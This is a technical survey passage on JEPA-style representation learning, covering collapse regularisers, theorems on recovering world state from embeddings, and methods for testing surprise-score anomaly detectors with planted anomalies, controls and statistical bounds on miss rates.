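A variance-covariance penalty like VICReg's puts a floor under every eigenvalue of the covariance matrix C. By Gershgorin's theorem, a standard result about eigenvalues,

λ_min ≥ minᵢ (Cᵢᵢ − Σ_{j≠i} |Cᵢⱼ|)

For any data and any encoder, if every coordinate has a variance of at least 1 and the absolute off-diagonal entries in each row of the covariance matrix add up to at most 0.2, then no direction has a variance below 0.8.

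The floor is weak when there are many coordinates. Suppose 2,048 coordinates each have variance 1 and every pair has a covariance of −1/2,047. The sum of all the coordinates is then constant, so one direction has vanished completely. VICReg's covariance penalty, the sum of the squared covariances divided by the number of coordinates, would be only 0.0005. Losing half of the directions would raise it to at least 1. The penalty is effective against widespread collapse but barely responds to the loss of a single direction, which could be the one needed to detect an anomaly.

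In *UniJEPA*, Lanji, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a similar bound for a JEPA trained on images and video. Their regulariser, like SIGReg, acts along random directions. If its value is at most ε, the smallest eigenvalue falls short of 1 by at most a constant times ε, so the encoder can't give every input the same embedding. The theorem assumes a continuous encoder and a predictor whose output can't change arbitrarily fast, but the proof uses neither assumption.

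The proof wrongly treats a small average over random directions as if it meant that every direction had a variance near 1. If the variance along one of 192 directions fell to zero, the variance along a random direction would fall by only 0.5% on average, so the constant in O(ε) has to grow with the number of dimensions. As printed, the regulariser also appears to be zero when every embedding is zero, so the theorem needs a regulariser that compares whole distributions, as SIGReg does.

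In practice, their regulariser helped. Without it, the embeddings collapsed to rank 3. With half the chosen weight, they reached 60% of full rank, and ImageNet accuracy was 71.8%, compared with 74.9% at the chosen weight.

An isotropic covariance matrix does not determine what the embeddings represent. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* points out that SIGReg constrains only the total covariance of the targets, not how much of it the context predicts. The total covariance could be perfectly isotropic even if the context gave almost no information about the target.

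*H-JEPA* (2026) describes a form of collapse in which the encoder gives each video sequence its own fixed embedding, the same at every moment, and the embeddings of different sequences follow a bell curve. The prediction error is then zero. SIGReg adds no penalty for this if it compares different sequences at the same time step. Mixing several time steps of a sequence into one comparison does add a penalty, but a small one, according to the paper. In its experiments with a range of SIGReg weights, every run collapsed in this way, and a larger weight only delayed the collapse. An anomaly that began halfway through a clip would not change such an embedding, so it would not change the surprise score.

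*Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) reports a milder case. It applies LeWorldModel, with SIGReg, to a scene with two balls, one of which responds to the model's actions. Distances between embeddings correlated at 0.40 with differences in the uncontrolled ball's position, but at −0.0008 with differences in the controlled ball's position. Although the embeddings varied widely, a score based on embedding distance would hardly change if the controlled ball were in the wrong place.

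### LeJEPA's argument for a Gaussian target

Why should embeddings follow a round bell curve at all? Balestriero and LeCun argue in *LeJEPA* that this shape is best when nobody knows what the embeddings will be used for. They compare two sets of embeddings that contain the same features and have the same total variance, one of them with equal eigenvalues. Someone then fits a linear readout to N labelled examples by least squares. If the labels contain noise of variance σ², the total variance of the fitted coefficients is

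(σ²/N) Σ 1/λₖ

For a fixed total variance, Σ 1/λₖ is smallest when all the eigenvalues are equal. Two eigenvalues of 1 give a sum of 2, while 1.9 and 0.1 give 10.5. If the fit also penalises large coefficients, unequal eigenvalues increase the bias for at least one task, such as one that depends on the weakest direction. For nearest-neighbour and kernel readouts, Balestriero and LeCun prove under smoothness conditions that the round Gaussian is the only distribution that minimises the bias.

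These results cover the worst case over all tasks and take the features as given, so they don't show that the embeddings are informative about anything in particular.

Balestriero and LeCun also prove that a test over all directions detects any departure from the target as the number of embeddings grows without limit. The proof uses the direction with the largest departure, whereas SIGReg averages over a random selection of directions, because taking the maximum would give gradients for very few directions at a time. Real training also uses limited batches, which matters a great deal.

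Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, generated batches of 256 embeddings with 64 coordinates, confined each batch to a random subspace, and adjusted the embeddings within it to minimize SIGReg. When the subspace had 48 dimensions, SIGReg's test accepted every batch as a round Gaussian, and its value was lower than on any of 1,000 genuine Gaussian batches. When the subspace had 32 dimensions, the test accepted 90% of the batches.

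The reason is sampling noise. When r of d directions share all the variance, the variance along a random direction differs from one direction to another with a standard deviation of

√(2(d − r)/(r(d + 2)))

For r = 48 and d = 64, this is 0.10. A variance measured from 256 genuine Gaussian samples has a standard deviation of √(2/256) = 0.09, so the two cases look much the same. More random directions don't help, but using 1,024 embeddings lowers the noise to 0.04, and with that many the test rejected the 48-dimensional batches.

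The problem also appears in trained encoders. Das and Chaudhari trained LeJEPA with 64-dimensional embeddings on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photos. On 10,000 validation images, the participation ratio of the embeddings was 22.6 after 40 epochs and 40.0 after 200. With that many images, sampling error explains almost none of the shortfall from 64.

They also argue that LeJEPA's two loss terms conflict. One term pulls together the embeddings of different views of an image, and it is smaller when ambiguous images, whose views disagree, get shorter embeddings. This makes length depend on direction, whereas the two are independent in the round Gaussian that the other term targets. Their alternative, PolarReg, constrains lengths and angles separately. They prove that if both match their targets, every eigenvalue of the uncentred covariance matrix lies within 2/√d of 1 in d dimensions, or between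 0.75 and 1.25 for 64 dimensions. A simple version of the method reached a participation ratio of 49 to 53. PolarReg enforces its guarantee better, but the guarantee still covers only how the embeddings are spread.

The same paper tests detection, using a small embedding norm as the sign of an anomaly. With an ImageNet encoder, this method separated galaxies, chest X-rays and retina scans from ordinary photos with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.95. It missed mild blur and contrast changes because the encoder was trained to ignore them. No theorem about the spread of the embeddings would have predicted which anomalies it missed.

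### Recovering the state of the world

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) gives the strongest positive result. It proves that, in a certain kind of world, LeJEPA's embeddings contain the world's complete state, altered only by a rotation or reflection.

Their world has N state variables s, such as positions and speeds, which are independent and follow standard bell curves. An unknown process turns the state into an image. By the next moment, the state has become

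s′ = ρs + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the same for every variable. Let h(s) be the embedding of the image that state s produces, also with N coordinates. Training minimises E‖h(s′) − h(s)‖² while h(s) follows a round Gaussian. The theorem is that the loss can't be lower than 2(1 − ρ)N, and that it reaches this value only if h(s) = Qs, where Q is a rotation or reflection.

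Since the variance of h(s) is fixed, minimising the loss means maximising the correlation between each coordinate and its own next value. Any function of Gaussian variables splits into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. From one moment to the next, the linear part has correlation ρ, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. If their shares of the variance are w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, the coordinate's correlation is

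w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + … ≤ ρ

with equality only if the coordinate is purely linear. Every bend in the representation therefore costs something.

This rules out the encoder from an earlier example, which replaced the state variable y with (x² − 1)/√2 and satisfied a variance-covariance penalty perfectly. If ρ = 0.9, the quadratic coordinate has a correlation of 0.81, which raises the loss from 0.40 to 0.58. Minimising the prediction loss usually favours discarding information, but here it favours keeping y because the embedding has exactly as many coordinates as the world has variables, and every variable is equally predictable.

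These assumptions also imply a detection guarantee. A rotation preserves distances, so if an anomaly moves a state variable by 1 from where it would have been, the embedding also moves by 1. For ρ = 0.99, the best prediction's error has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.99²) = 0.14 in each direction, so the jump is seven standard deviations. The guarantee covers only jumps in the N state variables. Smoke that never appeared in training isn't one of these variables, so the earlier three-encoder example still applies.

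*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) addresses the remaining rotation, which can mix position and colour in every coordinate. It proves that one can recover each variable separately if no two variables affect exactly the same set of observed quantities and their effects don't cancel. Recovering the variables separately would help an engineer find out what went wrong, but a straight-line surprise score doesn't require it.

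### How the guarantee degrades

Real training never reaches the exact minimum. Klindt and colleagues therefore bound the average squared distance between the embedding and the nearest rotation of the state:

E‖h(s) − Qs‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)², with D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ))

Here δ is how far the loss is above its minimum, and ε measures how far the covariance matrix is from the identity. If the loss is a fraction c above its minimum, D is roughly cN/ρ. With 10 state variables, ρ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.16 (1.6% of the state's total variance) when the loss is 1% above its minimum, and 2.6 (26%) when the loss is 10% above.

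The covariance error can be just as damaging. At any embedding scale, ε² is at least the number of dimensions minus the participation ratio. For the LeJEPA encoder that Das and Chaudhari measured, this minimum is 64 − 40 = 24, so the bound would be at least 24 out of a total variance of 64, even if the photos came from a Gaussian world.

A more basic problem for anomaly detection is that the bound limits only the average error over normal states. An average squared error of 0.16 allows a squared error of 160 on one state in a thousand, and anomalies are often rare states.

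In a simulated world with eight variables, encoders with fewer than eight coordinates recovered only about as many variables as they had coordinates, yet their participation ratio was as high as it could be. A four-coordinate encoder would score 4 out of 4 with half of the state missing. Above eight coordinates, the ratio fell below the number of coordinates, which could help in estimating how many variables a world has.

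When the theorem's assumptions held, a linear readout explained more than 99.9% of the state's variance in simulations with up to 2,048 state variables, using either SIGReg or VICReg. With 4,096 variables and batches of 256, SIGReg's figure dropped to 66%, but increasing the batch size to 1,024 restored it to 99.9%. A surprise score needs a predictor, but the theorem covers training without one. Adding a predictor made almost no difference in an eight-variable test, though Klindt and colleagues warn that a flexible predictor could compensate for distortions in the embeddings.

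### The same arm under two kinds of data

Results on Reacher, the simulated two-jointed arm, depended heavily on the training data. Klindt and colleagues trained the same kind of encoder on images of the arm from two sources. When they drew the joint angles from the Gaussian process in the theorem, a linear fit between state and embedding had an R² of 0.95 at ρ = 0.99. The R² never exceeded 0.5 when they used pairs of frames from 10,000 episodes in which a trained policy controlled the arm.

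The policy data broke several assumptions. The arm spent most of its time in a small part of its range, the angles weren't Gaussian, and one joint moved more steadily than the other. The table shows each joint's correlation between the two frames and how well a linear readout recovered its angle. The third column is the square of the second, which is the correlation a quadratic function of joint 1's angle would have if that angle were Gaussian.

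| Frames apart | Correlation, joint 1 | Joint 1, squared | Correlation, joint 2 | R² for joint 1 | R² for joint 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.991 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.992 | 0.984 | 0.982 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.981 | 0.962 | 0.963 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.915 | 0.837 | 0.863 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

When frames are two apart, a quadratic function of joint 1 is more predictable than joint 2. A two-coordinate embedding therefore has a lower prediction loss if it encodes joint 1 twice than if it encodes both joints. This may be why the readout recovered almost no information about joint 2 at this spacing, but did much better when the quadratic function and joint 2 were about equally predictable. Nobody has tested this explanation separately from the other violations. An exactly enforced Gaussian target would make it harder to encode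 one joint twice.

Klindt and colleagues recommend training data that resemble a random walk through all states. A car can't collect such data on public roads because drivers keep to lanes and head for destinations. Driving video is therefore much closer to the policy data, and the guarantee probably doesn't hold for it.

### Naming what must stay distinct

Another way to get a guarantee is to specify in advance which differences between observations matter. In *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) add a small network that must compute a chosen quantity p, such as a reward, from the embedding. They assume that the environment is deterministic, meaning that an observation and an action fully determine the next observation, and that the prediction loss and the added network's auxiliary loss both reach zero. Under these assumptions, two observations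 must have different embeddings if p differs between them now or would differ after some sequence of actions.

The proof starts with two observations that have the same embedding. The auxiliary network gives the same output for both, so p is equal. For any given action, the predictor also gives the same output for both, so the next embeddings are equal. Repeating the argument shows that p stays equal after every sequence of actions.

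The chosen quantity can be very simple. In one experiment, images contained zero to eight objects, each action added or removed one, and p was 1 for a single target count and 0 otherwise. The embeddings formed nine clusters, one for each count, because different counts need different actions to reach the target. Training with the prediction loss alone led to complete collapse, and training with the auxiliary loss alone separated the counts only roughly. A decoder could not recover the objects' shape, colour or position from the nine-cluster embeddings. When p was instead a fixed random function with 256 outputs, the decoder recovered position and some of the colour and shape.

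This theorem also implies that when both losses are zero, the surprise score is zero on every normal step and positive whenever the observed scene differs from the correct one in a way that affects p. The score would rise if an object vanished without an action, but it might stay at zero if the object changed colour.

However, the guarantee requires the embeddings to differ but sets no minimum distance between them, so a small prediction error could hide the difference. It also holds only if the losses are zero on the observations in question, which nobody can check for anomalies absent from the training data. Even so, if a detector has to notice the distance to the car ahead, training the embeddings to predict that distance is better justified than hoping that high-rank embeddings include it.

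### A minimum distance between embeddings

A bi-Lipschitz encoder does guarantee a minimum distance. As Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024), in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*, define it, there are constants L₁ and L₂, both above zero, such that for all inputs x and y

L₁‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − y‖

The left side prevents the encoder from merging different inputs. It also gives the most direct detection guarantee. Let x be the normal scene that should have followed and x′ the scene that did, and suppose the prediction lies within a distance e of f(x). By the triangle inequality, the surprise score is at least

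L₁‖x′ − x‖ − e

Any anomaly that changes the input enough to push this above the threshold is certain to raise an alarm.

No encoder that strongly compresses its input can satisfy the condition everywhere. Sixteen colour frames of 224 × 224 pixels contain about 2.4 million numbers. If the embedding has 1,024, then at every input a smooth encoder's output doesn't change at first order in more than 2.4 million independent directions, so L₁ must be zero. The condition could still hold on a smaller set of inputs, such as realistic road scenes, but an anomaly may lie outside that set. The condition would also require the embedding to change whenever the pixels change a lot, even when the cause is moving leaves, which latent prediction is meant to ignore.

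Even without compression, the constants are hard to control. Computing them exactly is NP-hard, so designers usually constrain each layer. If ten layers each have constants of 0.5 and 1.5, the guaranteed constants for the whole network are 0.001 and 58, a range too wide to be very useful. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi instead build a network that lets the designer set the overall constants with two parameters, but its input and output have the same number of dimensions.

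The experimental evidence is mixed. In *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023) tested such constraints in image classifiers that estimate their own uncertainty. The constraints reduced feature collapse (the loss of input information that the classifier doesn't need). They improved the detection of unfamiliar images on simple datasets, but not significantly on harder ones, such as CIFAR-100 and tissue images. They also made classification of altered images less accurate. For example, a digit classifier made errors based on colour once it had to keep colour information.

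Charpentier and colleagues also found that adding a reconstruction loss didn't prevent feature collapse, although Scardecchia and Yang's encoder kept most of its input with one. The two experiments used different tasks and networks, so a reconstruction loss may help, but it doesn't guarantee that features won't collapse.

### Density scores from the Jacobian

*Gaussian Embeddings* (Balestriero, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) proves that the singular values of the encoder's Jacobian, which measure how strongly the encoder responds to small changes in an input, can also indicate how common that input is.

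A one-dimensional case shows why. Suppose an encoder maps standard normal data to embeddings spread evenly between 0 and 1. It has to stretch the crowded middle and squeeze the sparse tails, so its slope at each point equals the data density, which is 0.40 at the centre and 0.004 three standard deviations away. With more dimensions, the product of the singular values of the encoder's Jacobian replaces the slope. High-dimensional Gaussian embeddings lie almost evenly on a sphere, so if the encoder maps no two inputs to the same embedding, the data density is approximately proportional to that product. The logarithm of the product is the JEPA-SCORE mentioned earlier.

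If the encoder merges inputs, the theorem fixes only a total over all inputs that share an embedding, so the score can be too high for some of them and too low for others. This weakens the guarantee in the case that matters most, where an anomaly has the same embedding as a normal scene.

On artificial data with a known density, the score's correlation with the true log density ranged from 0.64 to 0.94. In several large pretrained encoders, pictures of galaxies and handwritten digits scored lower than ImageNet photos. *LeCellModel* (2026) applies the score to gene activity in single cells and treats it as a relative measure within one cell type, because the data violate the theorem's assumptions. The score requires a singular value decomposition for every input, which takes a lot of computation, and *Beyond Generative Priors* describes it as impractical for repeated use.

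A more serious concern is that such scores may measure simplicity. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) ranked CIFAR-10 images by the density that different networks assigned to them. The ranking from I-JEPA, the JEPA they tested, had a correlation of 0.58 with how small each image becomes under JPEG compression. DINOv2 was an exception on these small, enlarged images, but it also favored simpler images among full-size ImageNet photos of eagles.

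The tendency to assign higher density to simple images didn't depend on simple training data. When Lu and colleagues retrained three image-generating models on only the 10% of images with the lowest density, which were the most complex, the new rankings correlated with the originals at 0.80 to 1.00. They didn't repeat this with a JEPA. Handwritten digits are very simple images but scored low in *Gaussian Embeddings*, so simplicity isn't the only influence.

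This bias could be dangerous in a car's camera system. Thick fog, a covered lens or a blank frame makes the picture simpler, so a density model might give it a more normal score than usual.

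## Testing the surprise score with planted anomalies and controls

The most direct way to test whether a surprise score detects an anomaly is to plant that anomaly in test clips and see whether the score crosses its threshold. This takes more work than computing a spectrum, but it measures misses and false alarms, which no statistic of normal embeddings can do. The test also needs controls, because a score can rise for reasons unrelated to the anomaly.

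### The procedure

1. Name each kind of anomaly and its setting, for example "a pedestrian steps into the lane ahead, in daylight, on a two-lane road".
2. Collect held-out scenes and make two versions of each that share their first frames. One continues normally and the other contains the anomaly.
3. Plant the anomaly at several strengths, from barely visible to obvious.
4. Set the threshold on separate normal clips and leave it unchanged.
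5. Report the share of misses for each kind and strength, and the share of false alarms for each setting.

The strengths of the planted anomalies matter because a damaged encoder may still respond to extreme ones. In the earlier two-number example, an anomaly shifts y and the threshold lets through 95% of normal inputs. The encoder that keeps y at full size detects half of all shifts of 0.22, while the encoder that multiplies y by 0.01 needs a shift of about 18 to reach the same detection rate. Both encoders would get perfect scores on a test that used only shifts of 20.

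The threshold has its own sampling error. Setting it at the tenth-highest score from 199 independent normal scenes gives an expected false-alarm rate of 10/200, or 5%. The actual rate could easily be anywhere from 2.5% to 8%, so it has to be measured on another set of normal clips. If a detector computes one score per second, a 5% rate means 180 false alarms an hour, so a usable threshold probably has to be much stricter.

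Editing can leave traces that raise the score by themselves. A sham edit, such as pasting in a pedestrian who stays on the pavement, checks for this. Hristov and colleagues dealt with a similar problem when they recoloured objects in PushT, the block-pushing task. Their copy of the simulator drew pictures that differed slightly from the stored ones, so they compared each recoloured picture with a newly drawn one in the original colours.

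### How many planted anomalies are enough

If a detector catches 59 planted anomalies out of 59, its miss rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. A detector with miss rate m catches all n independent anomalies with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. For m = 5% and n = 59 this is 0.049, so a detector that misses 5% or more would catch all 59 less than 5% of the time. With 58 anomalies the probability is 0.051, just above the 5% limit.

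The table shows how many anomalies a test needs to put the miss rate below a given limit with 95% confidence.

| Limit on the miss rate | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The tester has to choose the number of clips in advance, because adding clips after a miss until the result looks good makes the bound invalid. With one miss in a planned test of 59 clips, the bound is 7.8%.

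Good detectors often fail small tests. A detector that misses only 1% of anomalies has a 55% chance of catching all 59 planted anomalies. It has an 87% chance of missing at most two out of 124, a result that supports the same 5% limit on the miss rate.

A result like this bounds the share of anomalies missed only for the kind, strength and setting tested. Catching 59 pedestrians in daylight gives no bound for pedestrians at night or for smoke. The clips also have to come from 59 separate scenes, since 59 edits of one junction are closer to a single observation. For 95% confidence that the bounds for ten kinds all hold together, each kind needs 104 detections out of 104.

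The bound also applies only to the weights that were tested. Further training can invalidate it, and a change in effective rank is a good reason to repeat the test.

### Evidence that surprise scores respond to anomalies

The best-known positive results come from matched pairs of clips. Developmental psychologists show infants a possible and an impossible event and measure which one they watch longer. Garrido and colleagues used this design, called violation of expectation, to test V-JEPA. Guessing would be right in 50% of pairs. V-JEPA gave the impossible clip the higher surprise score in 98% of pairs in the IntPhys benchmark, but only 66% in GRASP and 62% in InfLevel-lab.

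Untrained networks are an important control because a benchmark can contain visual differences that favour the right answer by accident. Five trained V-JEPA models averaged 98.1% on GRASP's test of whether objects need support, while 20 untrained networks averaged 58.4%. The trained models were not significantly better than the untrained ones on the tests of colour constancy, solidity and collisions.

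This is good evidence that V-JEPA's score responds to some violations, but success on matched pairs doesn't imply success with a threshold. A detector on a road has no matching normal clip for comparison, so it has to rely on a threshold. Suppose the normal score varies between scenes with a standard deviation of 1, an anomaly adds 0.2, and each clip adds its own noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The abnormal clip then scores higher in 99.8% of matched pairs, because both clips share the same scene. But a threshold that lets through 95% of normal clips would catch only about 7% of the abnormal ones.

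Garrido and colleagues' figures are also best-case results, because they tuned the context length. When they judged clips individually, the highest surprise in a clip worked better than the average surprise.

Maes and colleagues tested three models in three simulated environments by making objects jump to random places. LeWorldModel's surprise score rose in all three environments. The scores of PLDM and DINO-WM rose in two, but neither rose consistently on Cube, the robot-arm task. A jump to a random position is usually large, so these results are weak evidence about smaller displacements. They are also average rises, so they don't measure how often a fixed threshold would miss a jump.

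In *Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable Representations*, Khan (2026) planted four kinds of anomaly in real video from a farm robot: jumps in position, reversed time, sudden changes in brightness and swapped colours. Khan compared LeWorldModel with a version that also used depth images during training. Both classified 78.7% of the clips correctly, but the gap between the average abnormal and normal scores was 0.067 for LeWorldModel and 0.120 for the version trained with depth.

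Khan considers the gap more informative than accuracy. However, the gap is measured in raw squared error, so it depends on the scale of the embeddings, and it ignores how much normal scores vary. Here the larger gap didn't produce more correct answers. The gap for brightness jumps more than doubled, from 0.114 to 0.247, which could be a drawback for a robot that drives in and out of shade.

The driving study by Jaiswal is closer to the intended use but provides weaker evidence. The learned score ranked complex traffic scenes with an average precision of 0.512, compared with 0.436 for chance and 0.438 for a forecast that assumes every road user keeps its speed and direction. But only 37 of its 66 highest-scoring recordings were complex, compared with 43 for a network with random weights. This difference is within sampling error, so the study doesn't show that training improved the top of the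 ranking, which is the part a detector would use.

A complex recording is also not necessarily abnormal. Jaiswal counted a recording as complex if it had any of 18 tags, such as an unprotected turn or a nearby pedestrian, and 577 of the 1,322 recordings qualified. The tag with the highest average score was stopping at a traffic light with no car in front, an everyday event. Recordings with several pedestrians nearby had one of the lowest averages. The ranking included the recordings the model had trained on.

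A low average surprise score is not evidence that a model is good. In *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization*, Jaiswal (2026) trained larger driving models on 63,000 recordings, either from one dataset or from a mixture of two. On new recordings from the second dataset, the mixed model's average score was 16.5% lower, which Jaiswal interprets as better generalisation. But shrinking every embedding by 9% would lower this squared-error score by about as much, and discarding features that vary between cities might also lower it. Jaiswal didn't test whether either model detects anomalies.

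### Six checks on what the score responds to

In November 2026, Hristov and colleagues published the most thorough study of what these scores respond to. They applied six checks, but not every check to every model.

| Check | Question | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Readout | Can a linear classifier separate possible from impossible clips using the embeddings? | 57.9% correct for V-JEPA 2, where chance is 50% |
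| Geometry | How far do colour changes and violations move the embeddings? | A strong hue change moved them by 8% of the typical distance between unrelated videos, a violation by 2% |
| Action | Does the error rise if the predictor receives the wrong action? | Yes, in all three models that take actions |
| Appearance and still frames | Does the error change when only the colours change, or when one frame replaces the whole clip? | Yes, sometimes in an unexpected direction |
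| Physical validity | Do impossible events score higher than possible ones in every setting? | No, the order reversed between two settings |
| Calibration | Does one fixed threshold work on new scenes? | 53.9% balanced accuracy, close to chance |

The readout result is real but small. A model trained to reconstruct pixels reached 49.2% and simple picture statistics reached 50.0%, so V-JEPA 2's embeddings contained some information about physical possibility beyond what these baselines captured. The same kind of classifier identified which of four colour and brightness versions of a clip it was given with 97.7% accuracy.

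Passing the action check shows that a predictor uses its action input, but not that large errors indicate physical violations. In DINO-WM on PushT, reversing the action raised the error by 0.003, while a hue change that altered the picture by a similar amount raised it by 0.050. For JEPA-WM, a related model with the same encoder, the increases were 0.003 and 0.017.

LeWorldModel's error also rose more for hue changes than for reversed actions in this comparison, which seems to conflict with its weak response to colour in Maes and colleagues' tests. The choice of colour may explain part of the difference. In 233 of 256 episodes, the error was higher when Hristov and colleagues painted the PushT block blue, like the agent that pushes it, than when they made an equally large change to orange, so testing one colour change is a poor way to measure the response to colour in general.

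For the still-frame check, they split 192 videos of simulated objects into 16-frame windows and scored each window with a V-JEPA 2 model. They then scored frozen versions of each window, made by repeating its first, middle or last frame throughout. The frozen versions had a higher average error than the originals. In a typical video, about 84% of the windows scored no higher than the average of their frozen versions. In a separate test, changing the hue of the whole clip lowered the error.

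A person can easily predict a frozen clip, but such a clip may be unlike most of the model's training video. The implementation also encodes all 16 frames before selecting the context, so information about the target can reach the predictor. The result is therefore a reason for caution about this particular score, but it does not measure how well the model forecasts.

### The sphere that stops or falls

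The physical-validity check separates an event's motion from whether the event is possible. A sphere falls towards a platform that is either solid or has a gap in the middle, then either stops at the platform's height or keeps falling. Stopping is possible only if the platform is solid, and falling further is possible only if it has a gap.

Hristov and colleagues rendered 256 variations of this scene with the Kubric simulator. They gave V-JEPA 2 the first 12 frames of each clip and scored its predictions for the other 36. They had chosen the threshold that best separated possible from impossible clips in 24 separate variations. The table shows the share of clips that scored above the threshold.

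| Platform | Sphere stops | Sphere falls |
|---|---|---|
| Solid | possible, 100% flagged | impossible, 54% flagged |
| Gap | impossible, 99% flagged | possible, 38% flagged |

Stopping had the higher average score in both settings, by about 0.007. On average across the two settings, the threshold flagged 69% of possible clips and missed 23% of impossible ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of possible clips passed and impossible clips flagged, was 53.9%. A real detector needs a threshold set on normal clips alone, so even less information would be available for setting it.

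If only the gap had been tested, the AUROC of 0.88 would have looked like good evidence that the score detects unsupported objects. On the solid platform the AUROC was 0.08, so an impossible clip usually scored lower than a possible one. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, but no threshold can correct the reversed order. The score responded strongly and consistently to something about stopping, which happened to coincide with the violation over the gap.

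Falls through the solid platform set off more alarms than falls through the gap. The model may be somewhat sensitive to solidity, but the two platforms also differ in appearance, shadows and how they hide the sphere. The experiment covers one model and one family of rendered scenes, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen in real video. But it shows that a planted anomaly needs a normal counterpart with the same motion. For a car that brakes for no reason, the counterpart is a car that brakes equally hard for a red light.

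Distances between embeddings didn't help predict the score difference. A regression on scene type and simple image statistics explained 77.1% of the variation in the difference between impossible and possible scores. Adding distances between the final-layer embeddings raised this to 77.4%, a change well within the uncertainty.

### Where in the picture the error rises

A score can also be right for the wrong reason if the error rises in the wrong place. For each pair of clips, Xu and Cai marked the first frame in which the relevant object's outline differed between the possible and impossible versions, and then the patches where it differed. They compared the error in those patches with the error over the whole picture.

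The 43 disagreements in 150 pairs mentioned earlier are weak evidence by themselves. The model was an early checkpoint trained on video from cameras worn by young children. The local score was right in 71 pairs and the whole-picture score in 66, both fewer than the 75 expected from guessing. Small random differences could have decided many of the pairs.

Another model trained on children's video gives a clearer example. On tests of whether objects move continuously, its accuracy was about 80% with the whole-picture score but 54% with the local score, taken at the violation itself. Most of its apparent success therefore came from errors elsewhere in the picture. A much larger V-JEPA model was more accurate on the same tests with the local score (73%) than with the whole-picture score (68%). Agreement between the two scores was about 89% both before training and at the end, so it does not indicate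 quality.

In one IntPhys pair, three of the four models had a higher error for the possible clip than for the impossible one exactly where the violation occurred. Xu and Cai suggest that motion present only in the possible clip may have caused this, but they haven't tested it. Hristov and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between V-JEPA 2's error and the amount of change between frames. Yet their frozen clips scored higher than moving ones, and the stopped sphere scored higher than the falling one, so a simple correction for motion would not fix all these problems.

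Someone who plants an anomaly knows where and when it appears, so also computing a local score takes little extra work. A useful result would be a local score that rises with the anomaly but not with a sham edit in the same place.

### Finding the faulty part

When a score misses a planted anomaly, the fault may lie in the encoder, the predictor or the distance. The two versions of a test clip can help to locate it. Let z be the embedding of the normal continuation, z′ the embedding of the abnormal one and p the prediction from their shared first frames. For straight-line distance, the triangle inequality gives

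|d(p, z′) − d(p, z)| ≤ d(z, z′)

The anomaly therefore can't change the score by more than it moves the embedding. If d(z, z′) is tiny compared with the normal variation in the score, the encoder has removed nearly all trace of the anomaly, and a better predictor could help only by reducing that variation.

If d(z, z′) is large but the score hardly rises, the prediction needs examination. For squared distance,

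‖p − z′‖² − ‖p − z‖² = ‖z′ − z‖² − 2(p − z)·(z′ − z)

This is negative when the prediction is closer to the abnormal outcome than to the normal one. Something similar happened with the sphere. The stop and the fall shared their first frames, so the prediction was the same for both, and on average it was closer to the fall, even above the solid platform. The two outcomes had different scores, so the encoder hadn't merged them.

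Min and colleagues developed a fuller version of this test in October 2026 for models that take actions. From each of 64 starting states per task, they ran the same 300 action sequences in the simulator and in LeWorldModel's predictor. They ranked the 300 outcomes by how close their embeddings were to a goal's embedding, once using the predicted outcomes and once using the encoded simulator outcomes. The table shows the rank correlation between each ranking and the physical distance to the goal.

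| Task | Predicted futures | Encoded real futures |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher (two-jointed arm) | 0.464 | 0.975 |
| PushT (pushing a block) | 0.193 | 0.631 |
| TwoRoom (moving between rooms) | 0.060 | 0.300 |
| Cube (moving a cube) | 0.020 | 0.033 |

On Reacher, the encoder and distance worked almost perfectly with the true future, so most of the loss came from the predictor. On PushT, the predictor also caused much of the loss, but the ranking was still imperfect with the true future. On Cube, the ranking was useless even with the true future, so a better predictor alone wouldn't help. Four other families of models failed on Cube in the same way.

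The problem on Cube probably comes more from the distance measure than from missing information. Maes and colleagues used a linear function to predict the cube's position from LeWorldModel's embeddings, with a correlation of 0.997. The embeddings therefore contained the position, but other features may have dominated the distance. This would be consistent with the poor match between embedding distances and physical distances that Zeng and colleagues found before they built PhyLatent. A whitened or task-specific distance might help in such cases, but a collapsed encoder, such as LeWorldModel without its regulariser, has to be retrained.

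### Splitting the error into two parts

The same data show whether the predictor gets the effects of actions right. For K action sequences from one starting state, let pⱼ be the predicted embeddings, zⱼ the encoded real ones, and p̄ and z̄ their averages. Then

(1/K) Σⱼ ‖pⱼ − zⱼ‖² = ‖p̄ − z̄‖² + (1/K) Σⱼ ‖(pⱼ − p̄) − (zⱼ − z̄)‖²

The first part is the error common to all actions, and the second is the error in how outcomes differ between actions. The split is exact because deviations from an average sum to zero, which removes the cross term.

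Suppose two actions lead to outcomes 4 and 6, and a predictor that ignores the action gives 1 for both. The common error is (1 − 5)² = 16 and the action-dependent error is 1, for a total of 17. If further training moves both predictions to 5, the total falls to 1, a 94% reduction, even though the predictor still ignores the action.

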